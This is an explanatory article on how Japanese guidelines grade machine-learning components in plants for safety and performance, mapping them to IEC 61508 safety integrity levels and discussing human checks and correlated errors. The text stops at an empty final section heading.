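# Assigning integrity levels to machine-learning components from safety and performance grades

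## Safety integrity levels and why machine learning is hard to grade

A safety integrity level (SIL) is a grade for how dependably equipment must carry out a protective action, such as opening a relief valve before a vessel bursts. Engineers set the grade before they design the equipment, and it determines how strictly they must work. The four SIL grades come from IEC 61508, an International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems. Two Japanese documents apply similar grading to machine learning, in which a computer derives its rules from data. The *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline* (2023), from Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), covers all industries. The *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021), from the Liaison Council of Three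 Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, covers refineries and chemical plants. Under both the AIST guideline and the plant guideline, as they are called here, developers grade a machine-learning component separately for safety and performance, and the two grades together determine one level of development rigour.

### Risk, safety functions and the four levels

A hazard is a possible source of harm, such as a spinning blade or a vessel under pressure. Risk combines how often the harm occurs with how severe it is, so rare reactor meltdowns and frequent car crashes can both count as serious risks, as the National Academies explain in *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). Engineering cannot remove all risk, so safety means keeping risk below a level that society tolerates. That level depends on context. For example, it is different for the same aircraft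 in military and commercial service.

A safety function is an action that brings equipment to a safe state or keeps it there. IEC (2004) gives the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. A hazard analysis establishes that once someone lifts the cover by 5 mm, the motor must lose power and the brake must stop the blade within one second. A risk assessment establishes how certain this has to be, based on whether a failure would bruise the operator's hand or amputate it, and on whether the operator lifts the cover many times a day or less than once a month. IEC assigns SIL 2 in this example. The level applies to the whole function, because the blade stops in time only if the switch, circuit, motor and brake all work.

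Each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failure, which IEC 61508 measures in two ways. For functions that act about once a year or less, such as an emergency shutdown, it uses the average probability that the function fails when needed. For functions that act often or continuously, it uses the frequency of dangerous failures per hour.

| SIL | Probability of dangerous failure per demand | Dangerous failures per hour | Risk reduction factor (per-demand functions) |
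|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10,000 to 100,000 |

*Safety integrity levels* (Engineers Ireland) lists a risk reduction factor beside each per-demand band. This factor is the reciprocal of the failure probability. A function that fails with probability *p* lets through a fraction *p* of the dangerous events, so it divides their frequency by 1/*p*. IEC (2022) gives the example of a valve that must open within two seconds when vessel pressure reaches 2.6 bar, with a risk reduction of 150. That corresponds to a failure probability of 1/150, about 0.0067, which is in the SIL 2 band.

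SIL 1 is a modest requirement. The sensor manufacturer Pepperl+Fuchs describes it as at most one dangerous failure per ten demands. In IEC's example, a plant without any safety function would suffer a single death about once in 10 years. A SIL 1 function with a risk reduction of 80 stretches that interval to about 800 years, though the accident is just as severe when it happens. With the smallest risk reduction SIL 1 allows, a factor of 10, the interval would be about 100 years. For a function that works continuously, SIL 1 means fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or roughly eleven years. Someone still has to support a SIL 1 claim with evidence, and IEC does not apply the standard below SIL 1.

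### Why engineers grade software by how they develop it

Dangerous equipment failures are either random or systematic. Random hardware failures come from physical faults, such as wear, that strike individual units at unpredictable times. According to the ILO Encyclopaedia, systematic failures come from errors in specification and design. The chip maker Analog Devices, in *Functional safety and Industry 4.0*, counts all software errors as systematic. Such an error is present in every copy of the product, always causes a failure under the right circumstances, and can be removed only by changing the design.

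Designers in the 1970s concentrated on random hardware failures. The IEC says the idea of the SIL arose because systematic failures became more important as systems grew more complex. It cites a study by Britain's Health and Safety Executive of 34 incidents involving control systems. The investigators traced 44% of the incidents to the specification, 15% to design and implementation, 6% to installation and commissioning, 15% to operation and maintenance, and 20% to changes after commissioning. Nearly two thirds of the failures were present before the equipment entered service. Thirty-four incidents are too few to give the exact percentages much weight, but the prominence of faulty specifications matters for machine learning, for reasons explained below.

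A failure rate suits wear, because an engineer can run many identical units and count how many break. It is a poor measure for software, because how often a fault causes trouble depends partly on how often the software's surroundings trigger it. IEC adds that nobody can in practice work out every failure mode of a complex system or test every possible behaviour. Part 3 of IEC 61508, on software, therefore sets out development techniques for each SIL instead of a probability of failure, as the Liaison Council notes. Programmers working towards a higher SIL must specify, design and check their work more rigorously. Engineers then infer that dangerous faults are rare rather than measure the rate, and this inference is reliable only to the extent that careful work leads to few faults.

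A product must meet both the hardware and the software requirements. If its developers wrote the software carelessly, it does not reach SIL 2, even if its components wear out slowly enough for that level.

### What machine learning changes

A machine-learning component is the part of a system whose behaviour comes from a trained model, such as software that judges from photographs whether a pipe has corroded. A misjudgment is a wrong output from such a component. For a yes-or-no question, a misjudgment is either a false negative, where the component passes a corroded pipe as sound, or a false positive, where it flags a sound pipe as corroded and sends an inspector there unnecessarily.

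The Liaison Council treats misses as a safety problem and false alarms as a performance problem. Developers should push the rate of misses as low as possible. False alarms waste time, but a plant can tolerate individual ones as long as average performance is good. Most maintenance systems need both safety and performance, and the two can conflict. A component that raised an alarm for every pipe would have no misses, but it would be useless. AIST describes a subtler conflict, in which a model trained on a great many risky cases sometimes performs worse on the others.

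A machine-learning model's misjudgments behave like systematic failures. Two copies of the model given the same photograph will ordinarily make the same mistake, even though neither has worn out. Software developers can earn a grade for guarding against systematic failures through rigorous work, but this approach is hard to apply to machine learning because rigour usually means care in meeting a specification.

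An engineer can state completely what the relief valve must do (open within two seconds at 2.6 bar), but nobody can specify in the same way which arrangements of colour and texture in a photograph show a pipe that needs inspection. That is why machine learning is used. According to AIST, conventional programming requires people to analyse the conditions of use in order to write the rules. Machine learning lets them skip that analysis, which saves labour but removes a step that quality control relied on. The National Academies conclude that the established safeguards against systematic failure do not generally fit a technology that is not driven by a specification. Ordinary specifications are also incomplete, as the British incidents suggest. This was already the largest source of trouble, and machine learning makes it worse.

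Training data take over much of the specification's role, but imperfectly. The National Academies warn that a learned model should not be trusted on inputs outside the range of its training data. That range is hard to define for images, because every picture differs from every other in thousands of pixels. Detecting when a new input lies outside the range is also difficult with current methods, and an engineer cannot find the gaps by inspecting a large neural network. The Liaison Council lists too little training data, overfitting (learning the peculiarities of the training examples) and poor adaptation to a changed environment among the causes of misjudgment. A line-by-line review of the code would not find any of these problems.

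Drift also makes machine-learning components hard to grade. Plants switch products, replace parts and age, so the data a component receives two years after installation may no longer resemble the data it learned from. Developers of ordinary software can to some extent analyse and simulate unfamiliar situations in advance, but AIST doubts that a system built from past data can cope with large shifts in the same way. Retraining is the natural response, but an update that improves a model overall can also make it worse in some situations, so a grade that was justified on the first day has to be maintained during operation.

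The National Academies note that an error rate of 5% counts as excellent on ImageNet, a well-known test of image recognition, while safety engineers expect some critical subsystems to have failure rates below 10⁻⁹. The comparison is loose because errors per picture and dangerous failures per hour are different quantities, and most misread pictures would harm nobody. For similar reasons, a 5% error rate doesn't show that a component meets the SIL 1 limit of one failure in ten demands. The error rate describes performance on a set of test pictures, whereas the SIL applies to a whole safety function when a running plant depends on it.

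### The two guidelines and their standing

These difficulties affected the use of AI in Japan's petroleum and chemical plants, where it could help with ageing equipment and a shortage of safety staff. In interviews for the plant guideline, one plant owner told the Liaison Council that without sufficient assessment "we cannot leave the management of important facilities to AI". That left only the unimportant facilities, which might need no inspection anyway. Another owner feared huge losses if a defect in the AI halted production, and said that its own departments would want a high level of reliability assessment, which was difficult to achieve. An AI vendor had trouble explaining the reliability of its product to such customers. The Liaison Council reports only a handful of comments and does not say how many firms held each view, but the complaints all concern the lack of an accepted way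 to justify the use of AI to other people.

AIST had by then set out a general method. Its Committee for Machine Learning Quality Management wrote the AIST guideline with support from NEDO, a Japanese public agency that funds technology development. The guideline was meant to let suppliers set quality goals, reduce accidents and show customers what they had done. The first edition appeared in Japanese in June 2020 and in English as *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline* (2021). The second edition followed in July 2021 and the third in August 2022, with an English translation in January 2023. AIST published a fourth edition in Japanese in December 2023 and, as of August 2026, still listed the English version as forthcoming.

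The plant guideline adapts the first of these editions. Its publisher, the Liaison Council, brings together the three ministries responsible for preventing disasters at petroleum complexes, according to a Fire and Disaster Management Agency press release (2020). The agency, the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry and the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare issued the guideline's first edition in November 2020 and its second in March 2021. The second edition clarified how the assessment of an AI component relates to traditional plant risk analysis, and added answers to common questions and seven worked examples, according to the agency's *Revision of Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability*.

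The Liaison Council adopted AIST's development requirements unchanged but applied them to more types of machine learning. AIST limits even its third edition to supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. The Council's plant guideline also covers anomaly detectors that learn without such answers and optimisers that learn by trial and reward.

Neither document is law. AIST describes its provisions as normative only for those who adopt them voluntarily. The Fire and Disaster Management Agency sent the plant guideline to prefectures and fire departments with a notice, *プラント保安分野における AI信頼性評価ガイドライン等の送付について* (2020), which it classed as advice under the Fire Organization Act. The Liaison Council adds that the guideline does not relax any legal duty. The guideline does have some indirect force through a notification under the High Pressure Gas Safety Act, which obliges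 operators who use AI in inspections to consider safety by consulting materials such as the guideline. The authorities revised the notification in 2020 to make clear that such use is allowed. NITE (2022), a government technical institute, also proposed that developers seeking an evaluation of AI techniques not yet tried on plant data complete the guideline's record form as a self-check.

### Three layers of quality

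Both guidelines divide quality into three layers. Quality in use is what users need from the whole system. External quality is what the machine-learning component must deliver for the system to meet that need. Internal quality concerns how developers build and maintain the component, including what data they collect, how they test the model and how they plan to keep it accurate in operation.

The Liaison Council illustrates the layers with a system that warns operators of trouble anywhere from 20 or 30 minutes to a few days ahead. At the level of use, operators want the system to detect coming abnormalities correctly under varied plant conditions, without producing so many alerts that they spend the day checking them. At the external level, the first requirement means the component should have few false negatives, and the second means it should have few false positives. The internal level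 covers matters such as whether the training data represent the plant's normal range of operation. Engineers assure the conventional parts of the system separately, under the existing standards.

In its first edition, AIST listed three external qualities (risk avoidance, performance and fairness) and eight internal ones. By the third edition, it had added privacy and AI security to the external qualities and listed nine internal ones. The Liaison Council keeps only risk avoidance and performance because the component assesses pipes and pumps rather than people.

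Assurance runs from the bottom layer upwards. AIST assumes that a single number cannot in general capture external quality satisfactorily, so it has developers establish that quality by assessing the internal ones. IEC 61508 takes the same approach to software, inferring good behaviour from careful work on the code, and AIST extends that care to data and training. The Liaison Council also requires a developer who wants to demonstrate reliability to test the component sufficiently and to show that other systems and human involvement limit how much depends on it.

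The two grades belong to the external layer, and together they determine the level that governs the internal layer. A development team first sets a safety grade, the AI Safety Level (AISL), based on how severe the harm from a misjudgment could be and how well people could avoid it. The team then sets a performance grade, the AI Performance Level (AIPL), which ranges from 0 to 2 depending on how binding the performance targets are. Each grade corresponds to a level of development requirements, from Lv 1 to Lv 3, and the component must meet the higher of the two levels. In the Liaison Council's illustration, the early-warning system has a safety grade of 0.1 and a performance grade of 1, which both correspond to Lv 1. If the customer wrote a mandatory detection rate into the contract, the performance grade would rise to 2 and the developers would have to meet Lv 2, even though the plant would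 be no more dangerous than before.

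## How the safety grade is set from severity and human avoidability

Both guidelines set the safety grade with a table that plots severity of harm against human avoidability. The development team reads the grade from the cell where the two meet. Under the plant guideline, the grade can be 0, 0.1, 0.2 or 1. Some cells hold an asterisk instead, which means the team must carry out a full SIL assessment or change the design.

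### Severity

The team first works out what harm would follow if the component misjudged. The Liaison Council measures this harm by injuries to people, direct damage in yen and, optionally, economic damage including indirect losses. The worst of these determines the severity row. A misjudgment that would destroy equipment worth 150 million yen but hurt nobody therefore belongs in row I, alongside deaths.

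Direct damage covers repair, replacement, cleaning, disposal, environmental remediation and emergency response. It excludes lost business, which at a plant can easily exceed the price of a broken part. Teams may choose whether to count such indirect losses, but the Liaison Council considers counting them inevitable if the owner is installing the component partly to prevent them. The money thresholds, 10 million and 100 million yen, match steps in the Japan Petroleum Industry Association's criteria for classifying accidents.

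For injuries, the Liaison Council intends row III to cover only scratches that need no medical attention, which is narrower than the English translation, "minor injury", suggests. An injury that needs a doctor belongs in row II, even if the worker misses no work. Row III′ is for scratches that the likely victims could easily avoid.

### Three classes of human involvement

The other side of the table holds the avoidability classes, which describe how the component's output reaches the plant.

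In the first class, which can be called "acts directly", the component's judgment is final and goes straight into operation or maintenance, as when a model adjusts a distillation column by itself. In the "human confirms" class, the component still reaches a decision, such as "this pipe needs no inspection", but a person always checks it and makes the final decision. In the "information only" class, the component makes no decision. It might display how far a pump's vibration has moved from normal, and a person reviews the display and decides what to do.

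The table below combines severity and avoidability. An asterisk (∗) means that the team cannot take a grade from the table alone.

| Row | Injury | Direct damage | Damage including indirect losses (optional) | Acts directly | Human confirms | Information only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Death, disabling injury, many serious injuries or an extremely large number of casualties | 100 million yen or more | Threatens the company's survival or seriously harms its operations | ∗ | ∗ | ∗ |
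| II | Serious injury, injury needing medical attention, or a large number of casualties | 10 million yen or more | Specific damage that the company cannot ignore | ∗ | ∗ | 0.2 |
| III | Scratch needing no medical attention | Under 10 million yen | Minor loss of profit | ∗ | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| III′ | As row III, but likely victims can easily avoid it | – | – | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| IV | None expected | Insignificant | Insignificant | 0 | 0 | 0 |

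A component that acts directly gets an asterisk even if the worst it could do is cause a million yen of damage or scratch somebody who had no easy way to avoid it. Human involvement helps in the middle rows but not in row I, where even a component that only supplies information gets an asterisk. The table accounts for a person's place in the process but not for how many errors that person catches, which would have to be measured separately.

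### Protection outside the model

Conventional equipment can lower the grade too. The Liaison Council separates external safety mechanisms from independent safety systems because they act at different points.

An external safety mechanism monitors the component's output and limits or overrides it, for example by blocking a judgment that falls outside a set range or contradicts another system's output. It can be hardware or software, but engineers must be able to show that it is safe enough using established methods such as those of IEC 61508. A second machine-learning model would not qualify. The Liaison Council considers it difficult at present to improve reliability by using several such models, and treats an ensemble (a group of models whose outputs a system combines) as a single component.

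An independent safety system keeps the equipment safe whatever the machine-learning system does. For instance, an interlock that stops a pump at high pressure has its own input and acts on the pump without using the model's output. The interlock limits the harm a misjudgment can cause, even though it doesn't correct the misjudgment, so the team may choose a lower severity row. The team may do this only if engineers have confirmed the interlock's reliability using the functional safety methods that standards such as IEC 61508 prescribe for protective equipment. Otherwise, the team must choose the row as if the interlock did not exist.

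### The five steps

The Liaison Council makes the table lookup part of a five-step procedure. The team carries out the procedure separately for each component at each plant.

**Step 1** determines whether the safety-related systems need a SIL assessment. If the equipment falls under the functional safety standards, the team normally goes straight to the detailed assessment in step 4. Other equipment goes to step 2. Equipment that falls under the standards doesn't need a new SIL assessment in two cases. The first is that an accepted risk analysis has already confirmed that the plant is safe. For example, a HAZOP study, in which specialists work through possible deviations from normal operation, may have found no dangerous scenario that the machine-learning system could start or pass on. The second is that proven independent safety systems protect the plant, so a misjudgment would not affect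 the existing safety functions.

In step 2, the team looks up the grade. If the cell contains a number, the team continues to step 3. If it contains an asterisk, the team either goes to step 4 or redesigns the system and starts again from step 1. The Liaison Council uses asterisks because the demand for safety may be stronger than current machine learning and its quality management can meet. If a team skipped the SIL assessment in step 1 because other systems seemed to protect the plant, an asterisk means it must now carry one out or redesign the system.

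The third step is to check for an external safety mechanism. A suitable mechanism reduces the grade by one level, such as from 0.2 to 0.1. Its design must be based on a SIL assessment, and it must operate at all times. If it is software, engineers must also pay special attention to its independence from the machine-learning component. It is less clear whether a mechanism can reduce 0.1 to 0. The procedure describes the reduction in general terms, as lowering the level by one, but the table's note about it appears only on cells containing 0.2.

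In step 4, the team assesses the safety-related systems in detail under the functional safety standards to determine which SIL the machine-learning component must meet. The result must be SIL 1 or no SIL. The Liaison Council prohibits SIL 2 or higher because of the high risk to safety, citing the state of international discussions in March 2021. It expects to revise the rule as those discussions develop. If the component would need SIL 2, the team has to redesign the system and return to step 1. The plant can still have a SIL 3 shutdown function, but conventional equipment has to provide it.

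In step 5, the team converts the result to a safety grade. SIL 1 becomes grade 1. If the component needs no SIL, the team uses the grade in the table, or 0.2 if the table shows an asterisk. The detailed assessment takes priority over the table because it is more rigorous. A component in row I can therefore receive 0.2, the same grade as one that could cause at most a scratch, if other protection reduces the risk enough.

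The conversion works in only one direction. The Liaison Council warns that a component cannot serve as SIL 1 just because it meets the requirements for grade 1. A SIL claim requires conformance to IEC 61508 itself.

### Why there are three grades below 1

IEC 61508 has no level between SIL 1 and "no SIL". This causes little trouble for conventional equipment, where "no SIL" means that ordinary quality control is sufficient. The Liaison Council points out that ordinary quality control is not as well established for machine learning. It therefore follows AIST in dividing "no SIL" into levels 0.2, 0.1 and 0, so that developers still have a definite target.

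AIST's *機械学習品質マネジメントガイドライン* (fourth edition, 2023) gives another reason. Online services and smart devices often involve losses so slight that makers of industrial products would not have counted them as risks. Existing safety standards would put all of these uses in one out-of-scope category, which gives developers little help in deciding how much care to take.

The decimals only rank the grades, so a grade of 0.2 does not mean twice the safety of 0.1 or a fifth of the safety of SIL 1. At grade 0, the Liaison Council adds no special safety requirements but still expects standard quality control.

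### Three lookups

The following cases use invented figures and assume that step 1 has not called for a SIL assessment.

The first component estimates the wear on a pump and displays the estimate to a maintenance engineer, who decides when to replace the seals. If the estimate is too low, the pump could suffer 6 million yen of damage, but nobody would be near it. This is below 10 million yen, so the case belongs in row III. The component supplies only information, and the grade is 0.1.

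The second component sorts photographs of pipes into "inspect" and "do not inspect", and an engineer confirms every decision. A missed pipe could drip and cause 4 million yen of damage. This is row III again, but the grade is 0.2 because a human confirms the decision. Suppose the owner adds a rule-based check that changes the answer to "inspect" whenever the last measured wall thickness was below a limit. If the check runs constantly and its design follows from a SIL assessment, the grade drops to 0.1. If the leak would also halt production and the owner counts that loss as damage it cannot ignore, the case moves to row II. There the "human confirms" cell holds an asterisk, which rules out the one-step reduction. The optional column for indirect losses can therefore determine whether a team needs a SIL assessment.

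The third component tracks the deterioration of a compressor and schedules its maintenance automatically. If it misses a failing part, flying fragments could seriously injure a worker and cause 40 million yen of damage. This puts it in row II, where the cell for a component that acts directly has an asterisk. The cell that would apply if an engineer confirmed each schedule also has an asterisk. If the component only provided information, the grade would be 0.2, but the owner would lose the automation.

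An independent safety system can also lower the grade. The Liaison Council describes a similar arrangement, in which a separate sensor detects any malfunction beyond a certain level and an independent system guarantees safety. Here the sensor would stop the compressor before the part broke up. The machine-learning component would then only spot deterioration early and help plan maintenance efficiently. The team starts again from step 1 with the new design. If it no longer expects injury or direct damage, the case falls in row IV and the grade is 0. Unplanned stops might still cost money, so the team may set a higher grade to guard against those indirect losses.

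The redesign does not change the model's accuracy. It lowers the grade from an asterisk to 0 because much less now depends on the model being right.

### How AIST's own tables differ

AIST's third edition uses a longer scale of seven safety grades: 0, 0.1, 0.2, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Grades 1 to 4 correspond roughly to the four SILs. AIST separates harm to people from economic harm, whereas the Liaison Council puts both in the same rows. The table below combines AIST's two tables and shows the plant guideline's result in brackets where it differs.

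| Expected harm | Unavoidable | Avoidable through human oversight | Human check or manual operation always needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harm to people** | | | |
| Several people die at once | ∗ | ∗ | ∗ |
| Death or injury of one person | ∗ | ∗ | ∗ |
| Permanent disability | ∗ | 2 (plant: ∗) | 1 (plant: ∗) |
| Serious injury | ∗ | 1 (plant: ∗) | 0.2 |
| Minor injury | 1 (plant: ∗) | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Minor injury that victims can easily avoid | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
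| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Economic harm** | | | |
| Threat to the company's survival | 4 (plant: ∗) | 3 (plant: ∗) | 2 (plant: ∗) |
| Serious damage to operations | 3 (plant: ∗) | 2 (plant: ∗) | 1 (plant: ∗) |
| Considerable, specific damage | 2 (plant: ∗) | 1 (plant: ∗) | 0.2 |
| Minor loss of profit | 1 (plant: ∗) | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| None | 0.1 (plant: 0) | 0 | 0 |

For AIST, an asterisk again means that developers must consult IEC 61508 or a similar standard for their field. They assign safety functions to the parts of the system and convert the component's SIL into the safety grade with the same number. Developers may also do this where the table already gives a grade.

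AIST does not expect any machine-learning component to receive grade 3 or 4. If the tables or a SIL assessment give one of these grades, the developers should reconsider the design of the whole system to reduce the risk from the component. A component can get such a grade even when it poses no danger to people, for example when a company's survival depends on decisions that nobody can override. The highest usable grade is therefore 2 in the AIST guideline and 1 in the plant guideline.

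Where AIST's table gives a grade of 1 or more, the plant guideline has an asterisk instead. For example, AIST gives grade 1 to a minor injury that nobody can avoid, and the developers can go on to the requirements for that grade. At a plant, the same hazard leads to a SIL assessment or a redesign. If the assessment gives SIL 1, the component gets grade 1, but if it gives no SIL, the grade is only 0.2. An asterisk always adds analysis without necessarily raising the grade, and it ensures that no plant component receives grade 1 without a SIL assessment.

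The plant guideline is more lenient in one cell. When no damage is expected but nobody can avoid a component's misjudgments, the component gets 0.1 in AIST's economic table and 0 from the Liaison Council.

The columns do not match exactly either. AIST's middle column covers cases where a person supervises and can step in. The plant guideline's "human confirms" class requires a person to verify every decision, which seems closer to AIST's last column, where a human check is always needed. Suppose an engineer must approve each decision and a wrong one could cause a serious injury. On a literal reading, AIST's guideline grades this case 0.2, while the plant guideline gives it an asterisk. The plant guideline is therefore stricter about human checking than a comparison of the cells alone would suggest.

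It seems unlikely that any of these differences come from revisions AIST made after its first edition, which the plant guideline adapts. AIST's lists of main changes for its second, third and fourth editions do not mention the safety tables, and every cell in those tables is the same in the fourth edition as in the third.

The fourth edition describes AIST's own one-step reduction, which applies more widely than the plant guideline's because it is not limited to grades below 1. If conventional software monitors and corrects the component's output and is itself of sufficient quality, the component's grade is one step below the level required of the whole system. However, a grade that comes from a functional safety standard takes priority. A component that neither contributes to the system's safety nor interferes with it has a safety grade of 0.

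AIST also relates its grades to two other standards, IEC 62998 for sensors used for safety and ISO 13849 for the safety-related parts of machine controls.

| AIST safety grade | IEC 62998 sensor performance class | ISO 13849 performance level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | A | a |
| 0.2 | B | b |
| 1 | C | c |
| 2 | D | d |
| 3 | E | e |
| 4 | F | – |

The correspondence between safety grades and performance levels appears in a note, and AIST describes it as approximate. It can help an engineer who knows machine controls see roughly how demanding a grade is, but safety grade 1 does not justify claiming performance level c or SIL 1 for a component.

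### Leaving out how often the hazard arises

The plant guideline's table uses severity and avoidability but not frequency, which was a factor in the IEC's example of the rotating blade. Engineers who set a SIL with a risk graph, a decision chart associated with IEC 61508, also consider how likely the event is. The Liaison Council leaves likelihood out to keep the lookup simple and focused on safety. It treats every hazard as having the same high probability, the highest that engineers consider when they set a SIL.

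The table does not account for frequency, which burdens developers of components whose misjudgments would rarely matter. For example, two components might each be able to cause a leak costing 5 million yen, with an engineer confirming every decision. One judges hundreds of pipes a day and the other is used only during an annual shutdown, yet both get 0.2 and face the same safety requirements. A SIL assessment would not help the second team, because a component that needs no SIL returns to the table for its grade. Frequency can therefore affect whether a component at a plant gets grade 1 or something lower, but it cannot move a component from 0.2 to 0.1. For a hazard in an asterisk cell, the assessment itself adds work, even if the hazard is so rare that the component needs no SIL.

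Because the safety grade leaves out frequency, the team does not have to estimate it. Any estimate for a new machine-learning component would be weak, since there is no operating record and the plant's data may drift. A team under pressure also cannot get a lower grade by arguing that an accident is unlikely. The grade stays valid if the plant later uses the component more often than planned.

An owner who installs the same model at many plants does not raise its safety grade by doing so. The Liaison Council treats a misjudgment that could spread to several plants as one that happens more often at a single plant, and the table already assumes the highest frequency. If the sites are alike, a model at twenty plants gets the same grade at each as it would if it ran at only one, even though a single flaw in it could cause trouble at all twenty.

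AIST also leaves frequency out of its tables, but its fourth edition contains a provision, missing from the English third edition, that developers may set an appropriate grade based on a risk assessment where the SIL for an application varies with how often the hazard occurs. This lets them adjust the table's grade for a rare hazard, but they then have to defend a frequency estimate, which they wouldn't need if they used the table alone.

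## Whether a human check makes misjudgments avoidable

The safety table also relies on people catching a component's mistakes. A component can get a lower grade because an engineer reviews its output, even if nobody has measured how many wrong answers the engineer would notice. By contrast, an external safety mechanism can lower the grade only if its design follows from a SIL assessment.

### The credit an operator gets in process safety

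Plants faced a similar question long before machine learning, because many rely on an operator to respond to an alarm. Engineers estimate the value of that response through layer-of-protection analysis, multiplying the frequency of an initial fault by the probability that each independent safeguard fails. Frederickson (2002), in *The Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA) method*, reproduces a draft annex to IEC 61511, the process industry's version of IEC 61508, with a worked example. A condenser loses its cooling water about once in 10 years, an alarm sounds, and the operator has to shut off the steam. The analysts assume this response fails one time in ten. With no other safeguard, the dangerous event would happen about once in 100 years.

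The risk reduction claimed for an alarm and the operator's response to it is usually limited to a factor of 10, which matches the weakest SIL 1 function. In *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, written for inspectors, Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats the alarm, the operator's response and the connected equipment as a safety instrumented system under IEC 61511 if a company claims more than 10. Rajeshkumar M. (2026), in *Operator Actions and Interventions In Functional Safety*, would allow more than 10 only with a human reliability analysis, which estimates how often people fail at a particular task.

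Not all companies keep to this limit. According to *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013), some allow no credit for alarms and others a factor of up to 100. Even a factor of ten may be optimistic. Logerot, in *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?*, questions whether companies do enough to ensure that the response succeeds 90% of the time. The draft annex gives trained people a failure probability of 0.01 without stress, but 0.5 to 1 under stress.

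The plant guideline's decimal grades have no failure rates, so nobody can convert its discount into a factor. AIST's whole-number grades allow a rough comparison because they correspond roughly to SILs, each ten times stricter than the one below. For harm that threatens a company's survival, AIST's grade is 4 if nobody can avoid the misjudgment, 3 if people can step in and 2 if a human check or manual operation is always necessary. A compulsory check therefore replaces a hundredfold reduction in risk, which is more than most process-safety engineers would credit to an operator without a detailed analysis.

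### What the check requires

*Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations* (Bridges, 2017) lists the requirements a human response must meet to count as a layer of protection. The first is independence, meaning that no single failure can disable both the response and another safeguard. In the cooling-water example, the alarm counts only because its signal goes to a different controller from the one that regulates the temperature.

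Someone who checks a machine-learning component needs evidence from a source other than the component. An engineer who sees only the component's estimate of pump wear cannot tell when the estimate is too low. Yet this arrangement falls in the "information only" class, which gets the largest discount. The Liaison Council describes a better arrangement for its early-warning system, in which the operator also looks at conventional sensor data before changing how the plant runs.

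Even in this example, the operator's check starts with an alert, so if the component misses the signs of trouble, the operator has nothing to confirm. Operators read the sensors several times a day before the system arrived, and they can catch a miss only if they keep doing so. The Liaison Council still places the system in the "human confirms" class, though it also assumes that interlocks protect the plant.

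The person also needs time. Bridges recommends that operators finish diagnosing and fixing the problem within half the time it takes for the process to become unsafe. That half should be more than 5 minutes if they can work from the control room and more than 10 if they have to go out into the plant. A warning 20 minutes before danger would leave them 10 minutes under this rule, which is just too short for work in the plant.

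Competence takes practice, because operators often have no time to consult a procedure once an alarm sounds. Bridges calls for a written guide to each response and enough training to keep the probability of failure below 0.1. This may mean one drill per operator, per alarm, per year, with recorded results. Operators must also have the authority to act on their own judgment, as in the Liaison Council's example, where they can shut down the plant. Disagreeing with the machine should also take little effort. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions for labelling data and corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra work.

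Finally, there must be few enough alarms for the operator to attend to each one. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, tested this in a simulated formaldehyde plant with 92 participants, mostly chemical engineering students. They gave four groups different kinds of support and gave every participant three faults to manage. In the hardest scenario, participants had to spend 18 minutes keeping a reactor from overheating during a flood of alarms.

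Participants whose alarms were ranked by priority made fewer errors in the flood scenario than those with unranked alarms (p = 0.034). This evidence is modest, since it comes from one of 31 comparisons between the two groups, and some would probably be significant by chance. Ranking made no significant difference to errors in the two easier scenarios. Another group, whose AI system detected faults early and recommended steps, reacted and recovered faster in the easier scenarios than a group with only on-screen procedures, but its error rate was not significantly different in any scenario.

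Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) report in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* that when a supervisor told participants overloaded by the alarm flood to concentrate on the reactor alarm, none of them did so exclusively. The participants were students, and experienced operators might do better. Still, the result suggests that a machine-learning component's false alarms, which the guidelines treat mainly as a performance problem, can also weaken the human check that lowers its safety grade.

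### When the component and the person miss the same cases

Suppose a component misses 10% of dangerous cases and a person checking the same cases would also miss 10%. If the two sets of misses are independent, 1% of dangerous cases slip past both. If they tend to coincide, more get through. Let *p* be the component's miss rate, *q* the person's, and *ρ* the correlation between their misses, which is 0 when they are independent. Then:

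P(both miss) = *pq* + *ρ*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*))

With both miss rates at 0.1 and a correlation of 0.3, the probability that both miss a case is 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.09 = 0.037, or 3.7%. The person misses 37% of the cases that the component missed, instead of the 10% expected if their errors were independent. The check reduces missed cases by a factor of 2.7, less than the factor of ten that process-safety engineers usually assume.

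Misses can coincide simply because some cases are hard for everyone, such as corrosion in a badly lit photograph. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 independently written versions of a program through a million tests each. The versions failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

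Even a weak correlation between a human's errors and a model's can make shared errors much more common. Amoei and colleagues give an invented example in which a doctor is wrong in 9.5% of cases, a language model in 7.5% and both in 1.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in only 0.71% of cases, so a correlation of about 0.1 doubles the rate of shared errors.

Showing that errors are independent is also difficult. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a model if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the rate expected from independence. At the error rates in their example, a pair with independent errors would pass in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. A plant would struggle to collect that many cases because real faults are rare.

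### How well people catch wrong AI advice

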